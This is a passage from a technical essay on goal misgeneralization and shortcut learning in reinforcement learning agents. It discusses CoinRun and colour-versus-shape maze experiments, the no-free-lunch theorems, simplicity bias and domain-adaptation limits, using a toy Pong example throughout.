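The bias can outweigh a difference in accuracy. In another experiment, the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Without the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%. In Pong, following the ball should earn slightly more reward than following the opponent's paddle, but that small advantage doesn't guarantee that training will find the better rule.

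Researchers used these artificial datasets, in which the features were obvious, because no general definition of a "feature" existed, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In experiments that varied the two independently, deep networks relied on available features more than a statistically ideal classifier would. The two are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label.

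It is less clear why training settles on simple rules. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that a simple goal constrains fewer of a network's weights, so more combinations of weights would produce it and training would be more likely to find one. A commenter replied that the order in which things are learned seems more important, which fits the toy calculation better. The post also describes an agent rewarded for chopping trees in a world where trees grow back faster if more are left standing. The agent first learned to chop every tree, and later to chop only when more than six remained. The simple rule earned less reward in that world, so training pushed the agent away from it, but there is no such pressure when two rules earn the same reward.

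### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of training settling on the wrong one of two solutions that fit equally well. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers used PPO to train agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The layout changed from level to level, so this was not strictly a fixed environment. But "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in every level, and adding more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two.

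The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, when it lies in the agent's path. The researchers measured how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agents hit the coin somewhat more often than this, so the coin had some influence on them.

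When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often in the test. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier report of the project, read the chart as showing a drop to about a third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that choosing training levels by regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return, also makes this kind of failure less likely.

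In a maze version of the experiment, the agent looked for a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere in testing, the agent still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped much less here than in CoinRun. Even when the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large. This is probably because the corner was still a good place to look, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level gets no reward.

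So a weak signal in the data sometimes overcomes the bias. Whether it does probably depends on how common the informative cases are and how much reward the shortcut loses in them.

Another test shows that a tie between solutions can be close enough for two parts of the same network to settle on different ones. PPO trains a network with two outputs, the *actor*, which chooses the actions, and the *critic*, which estimates the future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time kept moving right, past the spot that the critic rated highest. The actor had come to rely on a direction and the critic on the wall, even though they shared most of the network and learned from the same experience.

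The earlier report suggested that training settles on "go right" because it is a simple pattern of actions. The same commenter doubted that this explains the cheese experiment, since finding the way to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than holding one direction. Frequency of reward may also play a part. In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn points, agents trained with few keys collected far more than they needed once keys were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because agents had more chances to do it than to open chests.

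### Colour or shape?

The same team also tested which of two visual features an agent would follow when both fit its training. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 runs counted, which left out runs where the red line was in the way. In an earlier version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. This looks like a bias towards colour.

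Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found that the red line was often missing from the picture the agent received. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. The 89% is much weaker evidence of a preference for colour if the agent often couldn't have chosen the line.

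They then built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. A training run now took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes. Agents in a batch of 100 differed only in their random seed. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference.

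Most agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others trained the same way still chose the gem. The researchers' explanation is that computers store a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same training reward. An agent that uses the red channel can't see a green line, so it sees only the gem, while one that uses the green channel sees both objects, and the green line looks the same to it as the yellow one did in training.

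If this is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should be less likely to choose a red line over a yellow gem. The researchers tested this on 100 agents trained against a black background. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, which is a fairly strong relationship but leaves a lot unexplained. Another result fits the explanation badly. Agents trained on a red line against black had only one channel to use, so the researchers expected them all to prefer a yellow line to a red gem. About half chose the gem, and the researchers don't know why.

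They also trained 512 agents on a white line, again changing only the seed. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Another did worse than random movement when the lines appeared in a single colour channel. Neither behaviour would have shown up on the training task.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a more consistent pattern and a different preference. They trained 108 agents with PPO to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

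Each agent's choices were consistent enough to rank the objects by preference. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These predictions relied on other choices by the same agent. To predict choices from the training history alone, the researchers fitted a model to a larger set of 298 agents. Its predictions were correct 88% of the time, or 79% when they left out runs in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for the agents used to fit the model, but its error was only slightly higher on training histories not used to fit it.

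Shape usually had more influence than colour. The model assigns each feature a strength, about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Training on an object divides its value between colour and shape roughly in proportion to their strengths, much as the paddle received nine tenths of the score in the toy calculation. For a red cross, about two thirds of the value goes to the shape. For a red diamond, a little more than half goes to the colour. Real agents behaved the same way, with the one trained on a red cross heading for crosses of other colours and the one trained on a red diamond heading for red things. Of the colours and shapes that the agents trained to reach, black was the weakest at 1.6, as one might expect in a maze with black walls.

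The solution an agent settles on also depends on its earlier training. An agent that first learned to go to a red object and then trained on a red cross came to value crosses much less than one trained on the red cross from the start. Going to red objects already earned the reward, so there was little error left from which to learn about the shape.

### Why the colour and shape results differ

The three studies used different pictures as well as different numbers of agents.

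| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square in the agent's picture | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training colours | Yellow, which uses two channels | Mainly yellow and white, which use two or three | Red or blue, which use one each, and black |
| Seeds | Several | 100 or more per experiment | One per training history |
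| Usual choice | Colour | Varies with the colours and the seed | Shape |

The size of the pictures probably explains a good deal. An object two or three pixels wide has a colour but hardly any shape, so a network had little chance to learn about shape in the large mazes. The choice of colours also matters, because yellow and red overlap in the red channel. Changing yellow to red leaves part of the signal intact, while changing red to blue leaves none.

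But this explanation is incomplete. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent trained on red crosses still tended to go for a blue cross, which is absent from the red channel. Their network had therefore learned something about shape that carried over between channels. They also used a simpler network than the other two teams, and no experiment has varied the network, the picture size and the colours one at a time. For now, there is no general answer to whether these agents prefer colour or shape, because it depends on which colour, which shape and how the picture reaches the network.

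### Whether a failure belongs to the policy or the algorithm

D'Amour and colleagues had already shown that the seed can matter in ordinary image recognition. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many solutions that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on normal test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the normal pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

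D'Amour and colleagues emphasise the spread between copies, but the average is just as informative. Every copy lost more than half of its accuracy, and the seed only modestly affected how much. One test can therefore reveal both a weakness that every run shares and differences between runs that are due to chance.

They use the spread to distinguish underspecification from a *structural* failure, in which the training data reward the shortcut. In one medical example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks carried information that the pictures might not, so the most accurate classifier had to use them. In a structural failure, every seed should go wrong in the same way.

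Variation between seeds is good evidence that the training data fit more than one solution. Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the data fit only one, because a strong bias in the learner can favor the same solution every time. CoinRun agents failed in the same way across seeds, even though the coin was always at the end of the level during training and the data couldn't distinguish the two goals. Training a different learner on the same data, as the Pong comparison did, helps show whether the data forced the shortcut.

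A failed zero-shot test shows that the tested policy fails on the altered version, which matters to anyone who planned to use it there, even if another seed would have done better. A conclusion about the learning algorithm requires more runs, because one failing policy is compatible with an algorithm that fails on a tenth of its seeds and with one that fails on all of them. If ten out of ten seeds fail, a true failure rate below 74% is unlikely, since it would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Rare behaviour takes far more runs to find. A researcher would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 512 seeds.

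The objection is weaker when the failure is systematic. The CoinRun levels never showed whether the coin or the end of the level mattered, but training resolved that ambiguity the same way run after run, so the test measured the learner's inductive bias. People chose the network, input and algorithm that produced this bias, and they can change them. The measurement applies only to that combination, though. With the same algorithm and network, Brown and Young's agents followed shape after training on a red cross and colour after training on a red diamond.

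## What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not excuse

A defender of the objection can accept that people choose a learner's inductive bias but deny that they chose badly. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner does equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all the ways those cases could turn out. If no bias is better than any other, a failure on an altered version looks like bad luck.

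### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the result for supervised learning. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and a *target function* $f$ gives the correct label for each. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to guess the rest. Wolpert counts only the errors on inputs that were missing from the training data. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all possible target functions with $k$ labels. For any learner $A$, and any training data that leave at least one input unseen,

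$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{err}_{\text{unseen}}(A, f) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

With two labels, every learner is wrong half the time on average, the same as tossing a coin. Wolpert's own version also allows for chance in the learner and the target, and the conclusion is the same.

Wolpert's theorem applies even to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data and picks the method that makes the fewest errors on it. By the theorem, this performs the same on average as "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that makes the most errors.

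The tie between learners holds when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but Wolpert notes that it can fail for other measures, such as squared error. If the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) presents a separate theorem about algorithms that search for the best value of a function. The theorem does not apply to how a frozen policy handles new situations.

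### The proof in the toy game

In the toy version of Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are always level during training, which leaves two mismatched cases unseen. Either move could win in each case, so there are four possible versions of the full game. The table shows how many of the two unseen cases each policy gets right.

| Winning move: ball high, paddle low | Winning move: ball low, paddle high | Follow the ball | Follow the paddle | Up if either is high | Up only if both are high |
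|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Down | Up | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Up | Up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Down | Down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Every policy gets one of the two cases right on average. The four policies cover every possible pair of answers, so a cleverer learner would get the same average.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. If there are $n$ inputs, each with $k$ possible labels, and the learner has seen $m$ of the inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ target functions still fit the data. For any unseen input, each label is correct in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions, so whatever the learner answers is right in $1/k$ of them. A learner that starts by treating all target functions as equally likely therefore never learns anything about unseen inputs, because it still gives each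 of their possible labels a probability of $1/k$ after any number of examples.

Real Pong is a chain of decisions in which each move affects what the policy sees next, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy. Wolpert's focus on unseen inputs does suit altered versions, because a policy that faces a motionless road in Freeway is dealing with inputs it has practically never seen. Most learning theory instead measures error over all inputs, including those in the training data, and one can object that Wolpert's focus is artificial in other settings.

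### From the theorem to the charge of unfairness

The argument from the theorem to the objection would go like this:

1. Averaged over every possible alteration, all policies do equally well.
2. So no policy is better prepared for altered versions than any other.
3. So a low score depends only on which alteration the tester happened to pick.
4. So it is unfair to count the low score against the policy.

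The theorem supports step 1, at least for the toy. Step 2 doesn't follow, because testers don't draw their alterations evenly from everything possible.

Only the top row of the table describes a change like the lazy opponent, where meeting the ball still wins the point. In the next row, moving towards the ball fails whenever the opponent's paddle is somewhere else. This could happen if someone swapped up and down on the joystick for exactly those rounds, with no sign of it on the screen. The uniform average gives this alteration the same weight as the lazy opponent.

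Suppose instead that the top row has probability $w$ and the other three rows share the rest equally. The ball-follower then gets $(2+4w)/3$ of the two cases right on average, and the paddle-follower gets $4(1-w)/3$. At $w = 1/4$, all four rows are equally likely and both policies average one. At $w = 1/2$, the ball-follower gets twice as many right as the paddle-follower. If the tester uses only the top row, the ball-follower gets both cases right and the paddle-follower gets neither.

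In larger games, the uniform average gives almost no weight to alterations that preserve the point of the game. If there are a hundred unseen cases with two possible moves in each, any given rule is right in at least ninety of them under only about one in 65 quadrillion alterations. Under nearly all the others, it does about as well as guessing.

The theorem covers all unseen inputs, including new levels from the same generator that made the training levels. The argument would therefore also excuse a policy that had memorised its 200 Procgen levels and failed on every other level, or a spam filter that recognised only the emails it had trained on. Anyone who rejects tests on altered versions for this reason would have to reject nearly all testing in machine learning.

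### Wolpert's defence of the average

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution. He uses it as a tool for comparing algorithms. He also shows that a learner's expected performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. In the toy game, this amounts to

$$\bar{s}(\pi) = \sum_f P(f)\, s(\pi, f)$$

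where $s(\pi, f)$ is the policy's score on alteration $f$ and $P(f)$ is the probability of that alteration. The scores depend on the policy, and the probabilities depend on the world or the tester.

Wolpert adds that it isn't enough to show that real problems are unevenly distributed, because an uneven distribution could favour either of two learners. The learners tie again when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions. Someone who prefers one learner therefore has to argue that the real distribution suits it.

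Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that averaging over distributions raises the same problem again, since Wolpert gives no good reason to weight all distributions equally. They prefer a weaker statement that needs no average, which is that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. This gives less of an excuse for a policy that fails, because some other learner could have succeeded.

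Much of this dispute matters less for a test on altered games. The tester chooses the alterations and can publish the list, so nobody has to estimate how common different kinds of problem are in the universe. A claim about how a policy performs when cars are stopped needs only a distribution over versions of Freeway with stopped cars. The tester still needs a reason for including those versions.

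### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an older form of the problem in the 1950s. He defined something as *grue* if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, which would make them blue.

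"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. "Bleen" is defined the same way, with green and blue swapped. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

The toy game has the same symmetry, because each rule is simple in one vocabulary and complicated in the other. "Follow the opponent's paddle" produces the same moves as "follow the ball when it is level with the paddle, and otherwise go the other way", which sounds as contrived as "grue". But a learner that started from the paddle could describe "follow the ball" as "follow the paddle when it is level with the ball, and otherwise go the other way".

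Goodman's own answer was that people expect emeralds to stay green because they have a long record of making successful predictions with words like "green". A network that starts from random weights has no such record, though the people who design it do.

### Simplicity as a reply

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the uniform average is irrelevant because real problems have simple structure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Random data are almost always incompressible, since at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress much further.

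Goldblum and colleagues also find that neural networks favour simple structure, even outside the domain they were designed for. They turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into pictures and trained small image networks on them. The networks did well, although the pictures had no meaningful spatial layout. Language models with random weights also produced simple sequences more often than complex ones. They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about which inductive biases to build into a model.

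Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind by noting that it assumes a distribution favouring short programs and is therefore consistent with the theorems. He is correct, but Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that such a distribution suits many real datasets. Altered games pose a more serious difficulty because they are a different kind of test. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the existence of problems that a learner can't solve from failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

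A bound in Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the difference concrete. Give each rule $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with more weight for simpler rules. After $n$ independent examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the rule's error rate on the training examples, and $R(h)$ is its expected error rate on new examples from the same source. Suppose "follow the ball" and "follow the paddle" each have a prior weight of one in a million, and both fit 10,000 training rounds perfectly. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound guarantees an error rate below about 3% for either rule. Both rules stay well below that, because the ball and paddle are still level in new rounds from the same source. On mismatched rounds, which the bound doesn't cover, "follow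 the ball" makes no errors and "follow the paddle" is always wrong.

A preference for simple rules narrows the choice, because "up if either is high" and "up only if both are high" depend on two positions, while the other two policies depend on one. But it can't separate the policy that uses the ball from the one that uses the paddle unless one object is easier to describe, and that may well be the paddle. In Atari's Pong the ball flickers, so a rule for locating it from the raw picture could be longer than a rule for locating the paddle, which would make the shortcut the simplest policy.

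Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a learner should abandon such a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, measured by the length of the rule plus the length of the data when encoded using that rule. Their theory predicts that a learner starts with simple shortcuts and moves to a more complex feature only when it shortens the encoded data enough to offset the longer rule. In their experiments, neural networks moved through features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

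Suppose the ball rule takes 50 more bits to describe than the paddle rule, and the paddle is at the wrong height in one round out of a hundred. Recording those exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per round, so the ball rule becomes the better choice after about 620 rounds. If the ball and paddle are always level, there are no exceptions to record, and the paddle rule remains the better choice however long training lasts. More data can even do harm by making it worthwhile to learn a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere.

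### Biases that suit a particular problem

A learner can do well on one problem without having a bias that suits every problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish between learners that use only data and learners that also take a *model*, a set of assumptions about the problem at hand. A Bayesian learner, for example, gives no answer unless the user supplies a prior probability for each candidate rule. One can then prove that the method does well relative to the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly justifies a preference for simplicity only relative to a model.

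In the toy game, the model might be "points depend on what reaches the agent's side". Relative to that model, following the opponent's paddle is a mistake, even though the training record can't show it. Algorithms such as PPO don't require users to state such an assumption, so the assumptions stay implicit. Testing the policy on altered versions is one way to identify them.

This kind of justification is conditional on the model, which someone still has to defend. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any such defence will rest on further assumptions, which may need defending too.

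It might still seem unreasonable to ask for a learner that favours the ball if this would make it worse at other games. Wilson's idea of a *soft inductive bias* reduces this cost. A soft bias is a preference that data can override. One of his examples fits a curve by minimising

$$\text{error on the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on the $j$-th power of the input. Higher powers cost more, so the method prefers a straight line when the data lie on one, but it can still fit a complicated curve when the data require it. Wilson also describes earlier work on soft preferences for symmetry. They often worked as well as a built-in rule when the symmetry was exact, and much better than a built-in rule when the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

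A learner with a soft preference for the ball could therefore still learn a game in which only the opponent's paddle mattered, if training included enough rounds where the ball and paddle were at different heights. If they were always level, nothing in training would override the preference, and the learner would get that game wrong.

### Two possible games are enough

The objection has better support from a result that doesn't average over all possible targets. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that trains on labelled examples from one source and takes a test from another. The learner also gets a sample of the test inputs without their labels, which is more help than a policy gets in a zero-shot test. The paper examines three assumptions about the two sources:

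- *Covariate shift*: any given input has the same correct label in both.
- *Similar inputs*: the two sources produce similar inputs.
- *A shared solution*: at least one rule available to the learner does well on both.

Similar inputs and a shared solution are together enough to guarantee success. Covariate shift plus either one of them is not.

The proof uses training and test sources that have no inputs in common. It considers two labellings that agree on every training input and disagree on every test input. The learner receives the same information under both, so it gives the same answers. Each answer on a test input is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The learner's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

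In the toy game, the two labellings could be ordinary Pong and the game that awards points for matching the opponent's paddle. Neither game is absurd, so one can't dismiss this argument by saying it relies on strange alterations.

Ordinary Pong and its altered version satisfy two of the assumptions. The winning move in any given position is the same in both, and "follow the ball" works in both. The missing assumption is similarity of inputs, which Ben-David and colleagues measure relative to the rules the learner considers:

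$$d = 2 \max_{h,h'} \left| Q(h \neq h') - P(h \neq h') \right|$$

Here $Q(h \neq h')$ is the share of training inputs on which rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree, and $P(h \neq h')$ is the same share for test inputs. The ball and paddle rules never disagree in training and always disagree on mismatched rounds, so $d = 2$, its maximum.

Suppose the learner considers only "follow the ball" and "move away from the ball". These two rules disagree on every input, in training and in the test, so $d = 0$. Training easily shows which is right, and the guarantee extends to the mismatched rounds. The game and the data are the same as before, so the guarantee comes entirely from a bias that excludes the paddle rule.

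*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a related point about learners that train on some levels of a problem, such as short inputs, and must then handle the rest. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, reassigning inputs to different levels can raise the level that training must reach without limit. A guarantee therefore has to specify how the training cases are informative about the others.

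### Which bias a tester may ask for

Some inductive bias is unavoidable, and the objector is right that the training record alone can't show which bias is correct. But some biases can still suit a particular set of alterations better than others, and the score measures how well the policy's bias suits them.

The theorems also don't determine which bias a tester should expect. They apply equally to a preference for the ball and a preference for the paddle, so the tester needs some other reason to expect the ball. Such a reason is obvious for stopped cars in Freeway, because the aim of the game is unchanged, but much harder to find for a joystick that reverses without warning.

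Wolpert observes that scientists argue about almost every assumption behind their learning methods, but that nobody disputes the one that justifies testing on hidden data, even though it is very hard to express mathematically. Testing on altered versions of an environment also requires an assumption about which changes leave the task the same, and people disagree about that.

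## When relying on a shortcut is rational

Step 3 of the objection is that a learner that settles on a shortcut makes no error. Defenders of this step might call the shortcut a rational response to the data, which could mean at least three things. A policy is *training-optimal* if no other policy earns more in the training environment. It is *a good bet* if no other policy has a higher expected return, given reasonable beliefs about where people will use it. It is *faithful* if it does what its designer meant it to do. A policy can meet one of these standards and fail the other two.

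### What maximising training return permits

In the toy version of Pong, a policy can perform optimally in training by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Judged by training performance alone, the shortcut of following the paddle is therefore acceptable, but no better than following the ball.

Training requires a shortcut only when the shortcut earns strictly more reward than the alternatives. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from a human's labels. If the labels are always correct, the agent may learn to predict the labeller, but it doesn't have to. If the labels contain mistakes that a learner can predict, every fully capable agent will predict the labeller, because doing so earns more reward. Pong's scoring contains no such mistakes, since the game never gives the agent a point for matching the opponent's paddle while missing the ball.

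Following the paddle could still score higher in training than following the ball if the ball is harder to see. A ball-follower would then occasionally lose a point that a paddle-follower wins, so only the paddle-follower would be optimal in training. Whether following the paddle would also be a sensible choice for later use depends on how often the paddle is misleading there.

### The expected return of each rule

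Let $q$ be the probability, in any round after training, that the opponent's paddle has stopped tracking the ball. Assume that the paddle is then high or low at random, so a paddle-follower still meets the ball half the time. Its overall success rate is

$$(1-q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

Following the ball works wherever the opponent is, but suppose it costs $c$ in reliability because the ball is harder to see. The ball-follower's success rate is then $1-c$, and the shortcut is the better bet only when

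$$c > \frac{q}{2}$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. Over a thousand rounds, the paddle-follower wins about 950 points. A ball-follower that misses 3% of the time wins 970, and one that misses 8% wins 920. A ball-follower that never misses wins more on average than the paddle-follower for any $q$ above zero.

Results for the real game suggest that $c$ is small. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained and tested against the lazy opponent, whose paddle is a poor guide to the approaching ball, did slightly better than PPO agents trained and tested on normal Pong. The lazy opponent may be easier to beat, so this comparison doesn't isolate $c$, but it gives no sign that agents perform much worse when they rely on the ball.

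The calculation assumes that meeting the ball is what scores. A learner that relies only on the training record can't be sure of this, because a game that rewarded matching the paddle would have produced the same record. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner gives to the ball being what matters. The ball and paddle are at different heights in $q/2$ of the rounds, and in those rounds following the ball wins an average of $p-(1-p)$ more points than following the paddle. The threshold becomes

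$$c > \frac{q}{2}(2p-1)$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, it falls from 0.05 to 0.04. With $p = 0.5$, it is zero, so even a tiny loss of reliability makes the paddle the better choice.

### What could justify a value of $q$

The training record contains some evidence about $q$. If the paddle tracks the ball in 10,000 independent rounds without a break, the true rate of breaks in that environment is probably below 0.03%. If later rounds came from the same environment, this evidence would be enough to make the shortcut a reasonable bet even for a small $c$. But the record doesn't show how often someone will run an altered version, and more training doesn't help. As *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an agent with infinite data and computation would still learn only how to solve the training task.

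A learner could instead start with a prior belief about $q$, but almost any behaviour can be justified by some prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed this for AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives each a prior weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

Leike and Hutter take any computable policy and construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If this world has 91% of the weight and returns range from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most 0.09, so AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected return exceeds that. Experience never corrects the prior, because the punishing world and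 the normal one produce identical observations until AIXI deviates.

These priors are artificial, and the theorem doesn't imply that sensible priors lead to the same behaviour. But it does mean that "rational under some set of beliefs" is a very weak defence, since it would also cover a Pong policy that always moves up. The paddle-follower's position is similar in that nothing in normal Pong will change a learner's initial belief that $q$ is zero. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can help AIXI, but a Pong agent can't get the missing evidence by exploring.

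The best estimate of $q$ comes from knowing where people will use the policy. A designer who expects one round in ten to involve an opponent that doesn't track the ball can set $q$ at 0.1. But DQN and PPO have no input for such an estimate, and they resolve ties through their inductive biases. The influence of earlier training that Brown and Young found looks more like a side effect than an estimate of which mazes the agent will face next. A shortcut chosen this way may still be a good bet, but only by luck.

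### When limited training hides part of the problem

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) work out how an agent should act when it has trained in only some of the situations it may face. They start from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of a game in which the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), something relevant is hidden, like an opponent's cards in poker. They claim that limited training turns an MDP into a POMDP, even when the screen shows everything.

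Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is training-optimal. In a new zoo, it may misread the map because it has learned from a limited number of maps. If it misreads new maps more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows works better, although it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

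To define this problem formally, let $P(\mathcal{M})$ be a prior over possible environments and $D$ the training data. Together they give a posterior $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$, the probability of each environment given the data. An episode of the *epistemic POMDP* begins with a random draw of one environment from this posterior. The agent then plays the whole episode there and sees the state of the game, but not which environment it is in. A policy's return in this problem is

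$$J_{po}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

If the true environment comes from the prior, this equals the policy's expected return at test time. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies the same definition to agents that learn from a fixed dataset, where gaps in the data leave the agent uncertain about the environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts it with meta-learning, in which the environment itself varies. In the epistemic POMDP, there is one true environment, and the agent is uncertain about it.

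The best policy in this problem may *hedge*, meaning it chooses an action that is acceptable in all the likely environments. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. Button 1 earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, button 2 loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B, and waiting earns nothing in either. Pressing either button loses half a point on average, so a policy without memory should wait, even though waiting is not the best action in either environment.

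A policy that can observe and remember its rewards should gather information instead. It can press button 1 once, use the reward to identify which environment it is in, and press the right button from then on. On average, it loses half a point on the first move and earns a total of 8.5 points over ten moves.

The size of the possible losses matters as well as their probability. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every environment the agent considers possible and still do worse than random play on average. For example, if an action earns 1 point in 99 environments out of 100 and loses 199 in the other, always taking it loses an average of one point per move, while taking it at random half the time loses half a point. The inequality $c > q/2$ leaves out the size of losses because it is based on every missed ball counting equally.

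### What standard training misses

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, the policy either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer until the game ended.

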